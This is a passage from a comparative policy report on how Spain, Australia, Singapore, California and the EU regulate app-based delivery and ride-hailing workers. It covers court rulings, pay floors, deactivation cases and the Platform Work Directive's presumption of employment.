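The forecast was 400,000 TRADE workers, but by 2012 there were about 9,000 contracts, just over 2% of that. The Ministerio de Trabajo's *Resumen de resultados 4 trim 2019*, a summary of social security records, lists 8,936 people with the status at the end of 2019. The *Resumen de resultados 4 trim 2023* lists 7,269, a fall of 19%, although the total number of self-employed people had risen slightly to 3.35 million. At the end of 2023, about one self-employed person in 460 was a TRADE worker.

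The 75% income threshold cannot account for most of the gap, although a common explanation is that it is too high. It does exclude people such as the German courier with three apps, but the 285,600 people in the preamble had a single client, so all of them would have met it. If Spain is anywhere near the EU average of 13.9% in the 2021 labour force survey, more than 400,000 people there pass the income test.

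Some self-employed people who depend on one client fail the other conditions for TRADE status. Parliament wrote these conditions to keep out people who are really employees, and many people with a single client probably are employees. The conditions are also hard to apply. Valdés Alonso (2008), in *La regulación del trabajo autónomo económicamente dependiente en la Ley 20/2007*, called the design of the status extremely complex a year after the law passed.

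Another explanation is that registration is burdensome, mainly because it needs the client's signature and the client gains nothing by signing. An ordinary self-employed person does the same work with no right to time off or compensation, and nobody reports the relationship to the authorities. If the client refuses to sign or does not reply within a month, the worker can ask a labour court to recognise the status. Recognition then counts only from the date the client received the worker's request, so the client loses nothing by waiting. A person who depends on one firm for three-quarters of their income also has good reason to avoid a dispute with it.

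In 2015, Parliament gave workers the right to sue for TRADE status. The number of TRADE workers in 2019 was about the same as in 2012, which suggests that this right did little to change the balance of power between workers and their clients.

Spain's unions complained instead that TRADE contracts hid ordinary jobs. Some did, but this does not explain why there were so few of them. A firm that wants to disguise a job can do it more cheaply with an ordinary self-employed contract, as in Germany, and many Spanish firms seem to have done so. According to Qué!'s *Trabajo regularizó 47.200 falsos autónomos en 2025* (2026), labour inspectors reclassified 47,143 falsely self-employed people as employees in 2025, the most since 2018. That is more than six times the number of TRADE workers at the last count.

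### A Glovo rider with a TRADE contract

In September 2015 a man in Madrid started delivering orders by motorbike for Glovo, a Barcelona company whose app connects customers, shops and riders. At first he was an ordinary self-employed worker. In June 2016 he told Glovo that it provided more than 75% of his income, and they signed a TRADE contract, as parliament had envisaged. The contract gave him his 18 days off and let him work for others, as long as Glovo still provided enough of his income for him to keep the status.

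The Supreme Court's *Ruling No. 805/2020* (2020) describes how a Glovo rider booked time slots in the app and switched himself to "available" when each one began. He could let Glovo's algorithm assign orders or pick them himself from a list. He could refuse any order, even halfway through, and did this eight times between July and October 2017 without lowering his score.

For a simple order the customer paid €2.75, of which the rider got €2.50, plus amounts for distance and waiting time. Most of Glovo's income came from its deals with shops, in which the rider had no part. Every two weeks Glovo drew up his invoice, which he approved and returned for payment. In the year to October 2017 he invoiced €18,184. He paid for the motorbike, the phone and his own social contributions.

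Glovo gave each rider a score of up to five points, based on customers' ratings, efficiency in recent orders, and work at the busiest times, which the company called "diamond hours". A rider who was not active in a slot he had booked lost 0.3 points unless he could justify it. Riders with the best scores had first access to orders. The phone's GPS reported the rider's position throughout, although he chose his own route.

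On 19 October 2017 the rider told Glovo that he had a fever and asked it to cancel his slots. His score, which had been 4.8 the day before, had fallen to 1 by 21 October, while he was still ill. He came back on 24 October, delivered nine orders that day and nine the next, and his score reached the maximum of 5. Then he fell ill again. He did no work for Glovo after that, and in December he sued, arguing that he was an employee and that the company had dismissed him for being ill.

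A Madrid labour court ruled in 2018 that he really was a TRADE worker, and the High Court of Madrid agreed in 2019. Two months before that second judgment, the High Court of Asturias had decided that another Glovo rider with a TRADE contract was an employee. The Supreme Court takes such appeals to resolve conflicts between rulings, and all the judges of its labour chamber heard the case. On 25 September 2020 it held that the Madrid rider was an employee.

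The courts in Madrid disagreed very little about the facts. They disagreed about what the facts meant:

| Fact | High Court of Madrid | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| He chose his slots and could refuse orders | He organised his own work | His score depended on his choices, so his freedom was largely theoretical |
| He owned the motorbike and phone | He had the equipment he needed | The platform was the essential equipment |
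| Glovo paid him per completed order | He earned by results, like a business | Piece pay works that way, and he had no entrepreneur's chance of profit |
| Glovo's app linked shops, riders and customers | Glovo was an intermediary | Glovo ran a delivery service and set its price |

### The Supreme Court's reasons

The two main signs of employment in Spanish law are *dependencia*, or subordination, and *ajenidad*, which means working for someone else's account, so that the employer takes the product of the work and the profit from it.

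The judges began with subordination. Since 1979 the court had held that this does not require total obedience, only that the worker comes under the company's organisation and discipline. They added that technology has brought digital systems of control, and that courts must interpret subordination in light of current conditions. A rider who avoided the diamond hours would see his score fall and could expect fewer orders. He had no guaranteed minimum of work, so he had a strong incentive to be available as often as possible. Glovo did not need a fixed timetable, because another rider would always take the slot he left.

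The court also found more direct control. GPS let Glovo follow each delivery in real time. The company set a maximum delivery time, told riders how to address customers and forbade them to wear branded clothing. The contract listed 13 breaches that allowed Glovo to end it, some of which repeated the grounds for disciplinary dismissal in the Workers' Statute, the main law on employees.

On *ajenidad*, the judges noted that Glovo alone set the prices and the rider's pay, and that it also prepared the invoices. They considered the rider's motorbike and phone secondary, since nobody could do the job without the platform on which shops, customers and riders registered. The court had taken a similar view of couriers with motorbikes in 1986.

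The TRADE contract then failed for the same reasons. The rider did not organise the work by his own criteria and had no significant equipment of his own, so he failed to meet two of the five conditions in Article 11.2. He met the 75% test, but that test concerns only income.

The court conceded some facts that favoured Glovo. The rider was liable to customers for lost or damaged goods, which is unusual for an employee, and he bore the running costs of his motorbike. He was also free to refuse orders, at least on the eight occasions in evidence. The court's answer relies heavily on his score. This is more convincing than the similar argument in the German crowdworker case, because the rider's score changed almost every day, while the German platform's users kept their level even if they stopped working for months. The judgment gives less guidance on what would follow if a company removed the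 scores and slots.

The rider himself gained little, because the Supreme Court declared that he had been an employee but let the rejection of his dismissal claim stand. The lower courts had found that the 18 orders after his first illness disproved his alleged dismissal, and he had not cited a conflicting judgment on that issue, as this kind of appeal requires. The ruling came five years after he started delivering for Glovo.

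The ruling also limits the use of TRADE contracts for work managed by software. The more an app organises a person's work, the harder it is for them to meet the fourth condition, however much they depend on the app. Riders who work for one platform are therefore likely to be employees, while those who divide their time between several will often miss the income threshold.

### The Rider Law

The government, the main unions and the employers' associations agreed on a law in March 2021, six months after the ruling. The Rider Law, as Spaniards call it, took effect that August and made two changes to the Workers' Statute.

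The first is a presumption of employment for people who deliver goods for a company that manages the service or working conditions through an algorithm on a digital platform. Spanish law already had a general presumption of employment, so the main change is that control through an algorithm expressly counts as an employer's control, even when it is indirect or implicit. The rule covers only delivery, so a cleaner or carer who finds work through an app has to rely on the general presumption and the reasoning of the 2020 ruling.

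The second change requires companies in every industry to tell employees' elected representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects working conditions, hiring or job security. The representatives have no veto. Only employees elect them, so riders whom a platform treats as self-employed have no representatives to receive this information. Italy's new rules avoid this gap because they protect people whatever their employment status.

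In response to the law, Just Eat employed riders and signed a collective agreement with the two largest unions, while Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021. Glovo hired some employees but kept most of its riders self-employed. It redesigned the app so that these riders no longer booked slots or depended on scores, and could adjust their own rate within limits that Glovo set. These changes addressed the Supreme Court's points about diamond hours, but inspectors continued to treat the riders as employees.

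### What delay cost Glovo

A company can save a lot of money by contesting the status of its riders. Spanish employers pay social contributions of about 30% of salary, while the clients of self-employed or TRADE workers pay none. On the €18,184 that the Madrid rider invoiced, the contributions would be about €5,400 a year. A platform with 10,000 riders like him would save about €54 million for every year that the dispute continued.

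The authorities eventually sought roughly €450 million from Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines. In December 2024 the company announced that it would employ its riders, and it did so during 2025, almost five years after the Supreme Court's ruling. The rider's own case had gone through three courts in less than three years.

Criminal law added to the pressure. In December 2022 parliament had made it a crime to impose unlawful conditions on workers by hiring them under something other than an employment contract, or to keep imposing those conditions after an official order or fine. The offence applies only if the riders are employees, unlike the Italian offence of exploitation.

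In July 2026, lawyers for Glovo's founder and chief, Óscar Pierre, asked for the case against him to be closed and accused the labour inspectorate of bias and possible ulterior motives, according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). Qué!'s *Glovo, a juicio por los repartidores* (2026) reports that the Barcelona prosecutors wanted a trial. In September, the judge moved the case a step closer to trial, reasoning that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its riders despite court rulings ordering it to hire them (Público, *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo*, 2026).

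### Riders' jobs and pay

The law's effect on jobs and pay is harder to establish than its effect on contracts. Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed until 2025, so a comparison of Spanish riders just before and after August 2021 mostly covers people whose status had not changed. Deliveroo's departure also complicates the comparison, because its riders lost their work on that app and some probably moved to competitors.

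Becoming an employee could raise or lower a rider's pay. If Glovo had employed the Madrid rider in 2017 without spending more on him, it could have paid him a salary of about €14,000, with the other €4,200 going on the employer's contributions. His gross income would have fallen by about 23%, but he would no longer have paid a self-employed person's contributions, and he would have had paid holidays and sick pay. Whether he was better off would depend on who paid for the motorbike and how many hours the company gave him. Riders who had worked very long weeks would be the most likely to be worse off, since limits on working time apply to employees.

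The Rider Law may soon reach beyond delivery. In August 2026 the labour ministry opened a public consultation on extending it to all digital platforms, including those for domestic work and transport, as RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026) reports. In Spain such a consultation comes before a bill is drafted, so the ministry had about four months for the whole process before the 2 December 2026 deadline to transpose the EU's Platform Work Directive.

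## Australia, Singapore and California: categories written for app-based work

In Spain, a Glovo rider had to prove that he was an employee before he could claim an employee's rights. Australia, Singapore and California have passed laws that give many app-based workers a fixed list of rights without making them employees, so these workers don't have to prove employment to claim them. None of the three laws sets a dependency threshold, so the courier with three apps who had no holiday pay in Germany would be covered in all three places.

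### Australia's "employee-like" workers

Between 2017 and 2022, several Australians who had lost access to Uber or Deliveroo claimed unfair dismissal, but their claims failed because they were not employees. Riley (2026), in *New Rules for Fair Work in the Gig Economy*, explains that they could log on when they liked, used their own vehicles and could have several apps open at once, which does not fit the traditional legal picture of an employee.

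The Transport Workers' Union (TWU) wanted minimum standards for these workers, and the Labor government put them into the Closing Loopholes No. 2 Act of February 2024. The government consulted Uber, DoorDash and Menulog on the draft. The minister, Tony Burke, told parliament that workers who were not employees saw their rights "fall off a cliff", and that the bill would "turn that cliff into a ramp". He added that many countries make such workers employees, but that the government was not doing so.

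The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026), a draft review of the reforms, sets out the test. An employee-like worker is a contractor who gets work through a digital platform, does all or most of it personally, and has at least two of these characteristics:

- low bargaining power over the contract
- pay at or below what an employee would get for comparable work
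- little authority over how they do the work.

A food delivery rider qualifies if they have to accept the app's standard terms and earn less than an employed driver. Someone who finds customers through an app but sets a high price and decides how to do the job probably doesn't. The van driver who works for one parcel firm doesn't qualify if no platform is involved, although the Act has separate rules for contractors in road transport.

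The Act sets no pay rate but lets the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, make minimum standards orders for particular kinds of work. An order can cover pay, insurance, records and union delegates, but it cannot include overtime rates or rosters, and it cannot turn the workers into employees. The last limit matters a lot to the platforms, because no order can give a court a new reason to reclassify their workers.

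Riley defends this compromise by noting that one hour's work on a Saturday evening would cost A$205.20 under the award (the industry-wide minimum terms) that would apply to employed riders, because weekend work pays double and each shift counts as at least four hours. She doubts that anyone would pay that for a pizza. The example somewhat overstates the cost, since a platform could give its riders four-hour shifts. If a rider made eight deliveries in that time, labour would cost about A$26 per delivery, which is still expensive. Riley also cites a union survey in which only 47.6% of gig workers wanted to be employees.

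### The first Australian pay order

The TWU applied for an order for food delivery two days after the new rules took effect in August 2024. An advisory group then spent six months consulting unions and companies, and found almost no consensus. The TWU, Uber Eats and DoorDash broke the deadlock by agreeing on a joint draft, which they submitted in November 2025. The Fair Work Commission's *Minimum standards order and decision made* (2026) announced the final order on 11 August 2026, which took effect six days later.

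The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Rules in the on-demand delivery order* lists minimum hourly rates of A$31.30 for people who deliver food, drinks or groceries by bicycle and A$32 for those who use a car. Both rates go up by 50 cents in January 2027. Platforms must also provide personal accident insurance, which matters because several riders have died doing this work.

The bicycle rate is 18% above the national minimum wage of A$26.44 (McCabes, *Fair Work Commission 2026 Annual Wage Review*, 2026). But employees with no guaranteed hours are a fairer comparison, because they normally receive an extra 25% in place of paid leave. Riley found that a fast food worker with no guaranteed hours was already getting A$33.19 on weekdays and A$39.83 at weekends, without having to supply a bicycle and phone.

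Like British Columbia's pay floor, the order counts only engaged time. In one of the Ombudsman's examples, Fred finishes his last delivery two and three-quarter hours after logging in, but is engaged for an hour and a half. If he rode a bicycle, his pay floor would be A$46.95, or A$17.07 for each hour logged in.

Platforms may also average the floor over up to 21 days. If a rider earns A$45 in an engaged hour on Saturday and A$20 in another on Tuesday, the total of A$65 exceeds the two-hour floor of A$62.60, so the platform owes no top-up for Tuesday.

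The number of people who will benefit is unclear. The Straits Times' *Australia sets ‘world-leading’ minimum pay and insurance rules for gig delivery workers* (2026) gives a figure of about 250,000, while the TWU (2026) refers to tens of thousands. The larger figure may include people who deliver only occasionally.

The order largely reflects what the two platforms had agreed to, according to the Australian Industry Group's *Application for employee-like worker minimum standards order for on-demand delivery*, an employers' submission. Smaller competitors now have to pay the same minimum rates. The Commission will review this interim order if it publishes a draft order in either of two related cases about "last-mile" delivery. Researchers at the University of Sydney, in *Food delivery workers will get minimum hourly pay* (2026), see the order as a benchmark for ride-hailing and parcel delivery.

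Burke mentioned care workers who find clients through apps when he introduced the bill, but by May 2026 no order covered them and nobody had applied for one. Three academics told the government's reviewer that the organisations representing care workers may lack the money to apply, and suggested that the Commission start a case itself. No union had registered a collective agreement with a platform by May 2026 either.

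### Closed accounts in Australia

Protection against unfair deactivation (the closure of a worker's account) produced results sooner. Since February 2025, an employee-like worker who has worked regularly through a platform for six months can challenge a closure at the Commission. If the worker wins, the Commission can order the platform to reopen the account and make up lost pay. It can't award compensation instead, so a driver who has found another job and doesn't want to return gets nothing. An employee who wins an unfair dismissal claim can receive up to 26 weeks' pay.

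Workers had made 380 claims by the end of 2025, and the Commission had dismissed 63 of them, mostly because the worker or the claim did not meet the basic conditions. By 22 April 2026 it had ordered platforms to reopen accounts and repay lost earnings in eight cases. Most of the other claims had probably settled, been dropped or not yet reached a decision, so workers gained more than the eight orders show.

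Three of the eight cases involved accusations, such as sexual harassment or assault, that Uber could not prove. The Commission requires stronger evidence for more serious accusations. This protects drivers from false complaints, but a platform may have little more evidence than a passenger's message, and passengers have an interest in platforms acting on credible reports. Business Chamber Queensland's *Further workplace relations changes for employers under Closing Loopholes review* reports that the draft review recommended clearer legislation on the evidence needed.

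Uber also tried to end one claim by giving the driver his account back. Mohammad Shareef Hotak lost access in April 2025 after an alleged fight with passengers. He said he had asked them to stop using drugs in his car. According to a case summary on Mondaq, Uber restored his account after he filed his claim, then argued that the Fair Work Commission could no longer order anything. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), three members of the Commission ordered reactivation anyway and told the two sides to work out his lost pay. Without that ruling, a platform could have shut drivers out for months without compensating them, as long as it restored their accounts before the hearing.

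The most important ruling on algorithmic management came in April 2026. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the case of Umair Ayyub, who had made more than 5,800 deliveries in Canberra. Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85% in late 2024 but did not tell him until February 2025. Customers and merchants could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating.

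Before the notice that started his removal, 20 of Ayyub's last 100 ratings were negative. If people rated his work at about the average rate, those 100 ratings came from roughly 1,400 deliveries, and about one delivery in 70 received a thumbs-down. Nine of the 20 negative ratings had no explanation. In another, a merchant complained that he had no delivery bag, though he testified that he always used one.

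The software issued the warnings and the notice without human involvement. A review team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply but could consider only five preset points, which did not include Canberra's parking or the difficulty of delivering to blocks of flats. The Commission ruled that the government's code on deactivation requires a person to weigh the relevant considerations. It ordered Uber Eats to reopen the account and found that he should receive lost pay.

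Two drivers who represented themselves had earlier challenged the 85% threshold and lost. The rule had not changed, but it took a well-funded case, in which Ayyub had the union and a lawyer, to show how the rating was calculated.

The sums at stake are modest. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises a case in which the Commission ordered Uber to pay a driver A$10,609.53. Uber had cut him off in November 2025 and reopened his account the following July, and it argued that he lost nothing because he also drove for a competitor. Another driver, with more than 16,000 trips, lost his claim because the Commission did not think Uber had acted unfairly in responding to reports of substance abuse.

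### Singapore: pension contributions from several platforms

Singapore's Platform Workers Act took effect on 1 January 2025. It creates an intermediate category for people who drive passengers or make deliveries under a platform's "management control". About 70,000 people do this work, roughly 3% of the resident workforce.

Singapore's government drove the change together with the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the union federation that works closely with it. In August 2021 the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, spoke about delivery workers' lack of retirement savings and injury cover. An advisory committee made 12 recommendations in November 2022. The government accepted them and worked out the details with the NTUC and the platforms, and parliament passed the Act in September 2024.

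The main right is a contribution to the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme for retirement, housing and medical costs. Self-employed people had to save only for medical costs. Under the Act, the platform also pays in, and both sides' rates rise each year until they match those of employers and employees in 2029. The higher rates are compulsory for workers born in 1995 or later. Older workers can opt in but cannot opt out afterwards.

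Contributions depend on earnings after a standard deduction for expenses, which is 60% for people who drive a car and 35% for those on a motorcycle. For example, a 30-year-old motorcycle courier who earns S$4,000 a month has S$2,600 left after the deduction:

| Per month | 2024 | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's contribution | none | S$182 (7%) | S$442 (17%) |
| Courier's contribution | S$208 (8%) | S$338 (13%) | S$520 (20%) |
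| Total savings | S$208 | S$520 | S$962 |
| Left in hand | S$2,392 | S$2,262 | S$2,080 |

By 2029 the courier saves over four and a half times as much, but has 13% less to spend each month. The government reimburses part of the increase for lower earners in the early years. It did not force older workers to join because they would lose cash that many of them need now for their families and car loans.

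The scheme also settles who should pay when a courier has several clients, a question raised by the German threshold. Each platform in Singapore contributes in proportion to what it paid the courier. A courier who earns 40%, 35% and 25% of their income from three apps receives contributions on all of it, and no app can avoid contributing by staying below a threshold. A right such as notice of termination is harder to divide among platforms because it is not a percentage of pay.

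Injury insurance is more complicated because an accident happens on one job. The platform the courier was working for at the time must provide the same kind of compensation as an employer, including medical costs and lost income. It calculates lost income from the courier's earnings on all platforms in that sector. Otherwise, a courier injured while working for an app that provided a quarter of their income would be compensated for only that quarter.

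Platform workers can also form associations that negotiate binding collective agreements. The NTUC's three existing groups, for taxi drivers, private-hire drivers and delivery workers, took on this role. The Act didn't give workers a minimum wage, paid holidays or sick leave. It gave platforms several years to adjust, and it applies equally to their competitors. Platforms also have little reason to fight over workers' status in court, because the Act has already decided it.

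Customers have paid part of the cost. Grab, the largest platform, raised its fee on each ride from 70 to 90 cents when the Act took effect. The effect on workers' pay is harder to judge because platforms can also recover the contributions by raising fares more slowly or paying smaller bonuses. The contributions will not reach their full rate until 2029, so the first two years are weak evidence of the long-term effect.

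### California: Dynamex, AB5 and Proposition 22

California tried making app workers employees before it made them contractors with some rights. In *Dynamex* (2018), a case about delivery drivers whom a courier company had converted into contractors, the state Supreme Court adopted the "ABC test" for minimum wages and similar rules. A worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

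- A: the worker is free from its control and direction.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of its business.
- C: the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

Part B is the hardest for a platform to meet. A plumber who repairs a leak at a bakery is not doing the bakery's usual work, but an Uber driver provides the rides that Uber's customers pay for. Uber argued that its business was technology.

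The state legislature wrote the test into a statute, AB5, which applied from January 2020 and also covered unemployment insurance. Unions supported it. Many occupations asked for exemptions and got them, but Uber and Lyft did not get one. The attorney general and three cities sued the two companies, and in August 2020 a judge ordered them to treat their drivers as employees. The companies threatened to stop operating in the state, then won a delay while they appealed.

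Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms wrote Proposition 22 and spent about US$200 million on the ballot measure, which California voters approved in November 2020 with almost 59% of the vote. It makes app-based drivers and couriers contractors as long as the platform does not fix their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them from working elsewhere. They remain contractors even if the platform sets fares and removes drivers with low ratings, two facts that helped persuade the British Supreme Court that Uber drivers were workers.

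In return, drivers receive a pay floor, accident insurance and a written contract that lists the grounds for closing an account, with a right to appeal. Those who average at least 25 engaged hours a week on one platform also get a payment towards health insurance, and those who average at least 15 get half as much. A driver with 14 engaged hours on each of two platforms gets no health insurance payment, although 28 hours on one would earn the full amount. So this one benefit has a kind of dependency threshold.

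Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 in court. They argued mainly that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injured employees, so voters could not remove drivers from it. A trial judge agreed in 2021, but an appeal court largely reversed the decision in 2023. In July 2024 the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the drivers' contractor status, reasoning that voters share the legislature's lawmaking power. The court did not consider whether the law was fair to drivers.

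### An hour's pay under the floor

Proposition 22 guarantees 120% of the local minimum wage for engaged time, plus an inflation-adjusted 30 cents for each engaged mile. Tips do not count toward the guarantee. At the 2026 state minimum wage of US$16.90, the hourly part of the guarantee is US$20.28.

The table uses the example of a driver who is logged in for an hour and engaged for 40 minutes of it. The driver covers 15 miles while engaged and another five between trips, and the car costs 50 cents a mile to run, or US$10 in total. The table compares the floor with a version that also counts waiting time, as the British court did in its ruling on Uber, and with the case of an employee whose employer refunds the cost of the car, as California law requires.

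| | Proposition 22 | Same rates, waiting time included | Employee on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid time | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Pay for time | $13.52 | $20.28 | $16.90 |
| Payment for the car | $4.50 | $4.50 | $10.00 |
| Total | $18.02 | $24.78 | $26.90 |
| Left after car costs | $8.02 | $14.78 | $16.90 |

The driver loses US$6.76 in this hour because waiting time is not counted. Even if it were counted, the driver would keep less than the minimum wage, because the mileage payment does not cover the real cost of the car. Inflation adjustments since 2020 add about a dollar to the first two columns.

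The assumed cost of the car affects what the driver keeps almost as much as the waiting time does. Someone who would own the car anyway might count only fuel and extra wear. If that comes to 25 cents a mile, the driver keeps US$13.02 under the current rules. Someone who bought the car for this work has to count the loan and insurance too, and may keep less than the US$8.02 in the table.

### What drivers earn

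The same two assumptions explain most of the disagreement between studies of drivers' pay. In *The Uber/Lyft Ballot Initiative Guarantees only $5.64 an Hour* (2019), Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, worked from the text of the measure, not from pay records. They started with the 2021 guarantee of US$15.60 an hour and deducted a third for unpaid waiting. They then subtracted car costs above the mileage payment, using the tax authority's rate of 58 cents a mile, and the payroll taxes and benefits that an employer would pay. The result is the least the law allows, and many drivers earn more.

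Two 2020 studies of Seattle come close to a direct test of how the choice of method affects estimates of drivers' earnings. James Parrott and Reich, writing for the city, estimated that drivers made US$9.73 an hour after expenses. Louis Hyman and colleagues at Cornell, using trip records supplied by Uber and Lyft, found a median of US$23.25. Parrott and Reich counted the full cost of owning a car, while the Cornell team counted only the additional costs of driving for most drivers, reasoning that they already had a car. The two studies also treated time differently. Drivers with two apps open can be waiting on both, and adding up each app's hours counts that time twice.

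The Cornell team had much better trip data, but it depended on the companies to provide it. Its view of costs suits a person who drives a few hours at weekends, while Parrott and Reich's suits full-time drivers, who provide a large share of the trips. A pay floor ought to protect the people who rely on the work, so their costs seem the better guide for setting one.

In 2024 the Berkeley group studied actual earnings, using January 2022 records from more than 1,000 drivers in five metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, who tracked their work with an independent app. The median passenger driver in California earned about US$7 an hour, including tips, after costs. People who install such an app may not be typical drivers, and the estimate again deducts the full cost of a car. Uber's figure for California is more than US$30 an hour, but it covers only engaged time and is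 before expenses. Deducting a third for waiting would reduce US$30 to US$20, still before expenses.

In California, nobody has clear responsibility for checking that the platforms pay the guaranteed minimum. The news site CalMatters reported in 2024 that no state agency had taken on enforcing Proposition 22, and that the state labor department considered drivers' claims outside its powers because the drivers were no longer employees. A driver who thinks the engaged time is wrong has to take it up with the company that measured it or go to arbitration. In Australia, the Fair Work Ombudsman monitors the pay order, and courts can fine a platform that breaks it.

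The platforms kept their business model and avoided payroll taxes, overtime and unemployment insurance. Jacobs and Reich estimated that Uber and Lyft would have owed California US$413 million in unemployment contributions for 2014 to 2019 if their drivers had been employees. Uber added a fee to each trip to cover some of the cost of the new benefits.

### Bargaining as contractors

Proposition 22 left drivers, like most other contractors, without a right to bargain collectively. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1340, which lets the state's roughly 800,000 ride-hailing drivers join a union and negotiate with the platforms while remaining contractors. State supervision is meant to keep the process within competition law. A union that wins the support of 30% of active drivers can bargain for all of them. The law does not cover food-delivery couriers.

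The Service Employees International Union, which had helped to fight Proposition 22 in court, sponsored the bill. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition in a deal with the governor and legislators. In exchange, the state cut the insurance they must carry for accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured motorists from US$1 million to US$60,000 per person and US$300,000 per accident. The companies had long complained about the price of this cover and said that lower costs would mean cheaper fares. A driver badly hurt by an uninsured motorist can now claim less from that policy, so drivers lost some insurance protection in the deal that gave them bargaining rights.

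## The EU Platform Work Directive: a presumption of employment and rules for algorithms

Australia, Singapore and California gave app-based workers a set of rights without making them employees. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, creates no category between employee and self-employed. Each country keeps its own definition of an employee, but the directive should make it easier for people who work through apps to prove that they meet it. It also restricts how platforms may use software to manage people, and most of those restrictions protect the self-employed too.

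A directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Each of the 27 member states has to write it into its own law, a step called transposition. The deadline for this directive was 2 December 2026.

In 2021, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, forecast that about 43 million people in the EU would do platform work in 2025. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status and that public budgets lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions.

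### Which companies count as platforms

The directive defines a platform as a company that provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request. Organising people's paid work must be an essential part of that service, and the company must use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the people work in the EU.

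The directive clearly covers Uber and Glovo, as well as the German app that paid people to photograph shop shelves. It does not cover Airbnb, whose main business is letting property. It covers an app that assigns a cleaner to each customer, but not a website where cleaners only advertise. Spain's presumption of employment covers only delivery, so Littler, a law firm that represents employers, expects ride-hailing, home services and professional services in Spain to face more scrutiny (*EU Platform Work Directive*).

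The directive probably covers a van driver who delivers parcels for a single firm if customers book online and software assigns the rounds and tracks the van. It does not apply if a dispatcher phones the driver each morning with a list of addresses.

### How the presumption works

Article 5 requires each country to presume an employment relationship when a court or authority finds facts that indicate direction and control. The platform can then try to prove that the person is not an employee under national law.

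Suppose a ride-hailing driver claims holiday pay and shows the judge that the app sets the fare, records every route and has warned the driver about low ratings. If the judge accepts that these facts indicate control, the platform has to prove that the driver is self-employed. It might show that drivers log in when they like, refuse trips without a penalty and work for competitors. If the judge is still undecided, the driver wins, whereas without the presumption the driver would normally lose.

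The presumption therefore matters most in close cases and where the platform holds the evidence. Article 21 strengthens it by letting courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information about its software.

The presumption could still be weak. Largely the same facts indicate control and prove employment, so a strict judge might ask for so many of them that a driver has to prove employment before the presumption applies. The directive tries to prevent this. Its preamble says the requirements should not be burdensome, and Article 5 forbids countries to make it harder than before for workers to prove their status.

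National law decides most of the rest, including who is an employee and what counts as direction and control, although courts must take the case law of the EU's Court of Justice into account. Courts in different countries could therefore reach different results about the same app. Italian courts long looked for specific orders, while Germany's Federal Labour Court accepted incentives as a form of control in 2020. Article 4 reduces the difference somewhat by requiring courts to look mainly at how the work is done, including the use of automated systems, whatever the contract says.

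The test does not consider what share of a worker's income comes from each platform. The German courier with three apps could be an employee of all three if each directs and controls the work. But a translator who gets every job from one platform, and sets their own prices and methods, remains self-employed however much they depend on it. An intermediate category could protect the translator, but the presumption only helps people whom a platform has misclassified.

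The presumption also covers only the period from 2 December 2026, so any earlier misclassification falls under the older rules. It does not apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it. Social contributions are a large part of what platforms save by misclassifying people, so this exclusion leaves much of that saving outside the presumption.

A labour authority that suspects misclassification must act on it, so workers do not have to bring every case themselves. Countries must also provide for penalties when a platform refuses to comply with a ruling on status. Glovo kept most of its Spanish riders self-employed for more than four years after it lost in Spain's Supreme Court.

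Article 3 requires the same level of protection for people hired by a subcontractor as for those with a direct contract, with joint liability "where appropriate". Under joint liability, riders in Germany could claim wages from the platform if the subcontractor that employs them does not pay. However, a government can decide that some other mechanism is enough. The Commission must examine the effect of subcontracting when it reviews the directive in 2029.

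### The criteria that governments dropped

The Commission's proposal of December 2021 listed the facts that would trigger the presumption. A platform would have had to do at least two of these five things:

- set the pay, or an upper limit on it
- impose binding rules on appearance, conduct towards customers or how to do the work
- supervise the work or check its quality, including electronically
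- restrict people's freedom to choose their hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute
- restrict their freedom to build up customers or work for others.

In June 2023 the Council, in which the national governments vote, adopted a version that split the fourth criterion into three and required three of the resulting seven to be met. The European Parliament wanted a presumption that did not depend on such a list.

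The first two versions could give different results for the same riders. For example, a delivery app might fix the fee for each order and track riders by GPS, but let them choose their hours, refuse orders, send substitutes and work for rivals. This would meet two criteria, so the riders would have been presumed employees under the Commission's version but not under the Council's.

Negotiators settled on two out of five indicators in December 2023, but a group of governments that included France refused. They tried again in February 2024 without the list. EU Reporter's *Protections for delivery riders, taxi drivers and carers* recounts that France, Germany, Greece and Estonia blocked that version too, 799 days after the Commission's proposal. Eunews explained that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and four countries were enough to stop the law. Greece and Estonia then changed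 their position, and on 11 March 2024 ministers agreed on the final compromise, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) records.

The list was dropped mainly because governments could not agree how easy its criteria should be to meet, and without it each could keep its own legal test. Dropping it made the law less predictable, but a company can design an app around a list more easily than around a general standard. Glovo did something similar when it removed scores and bookable slots after losing in court.

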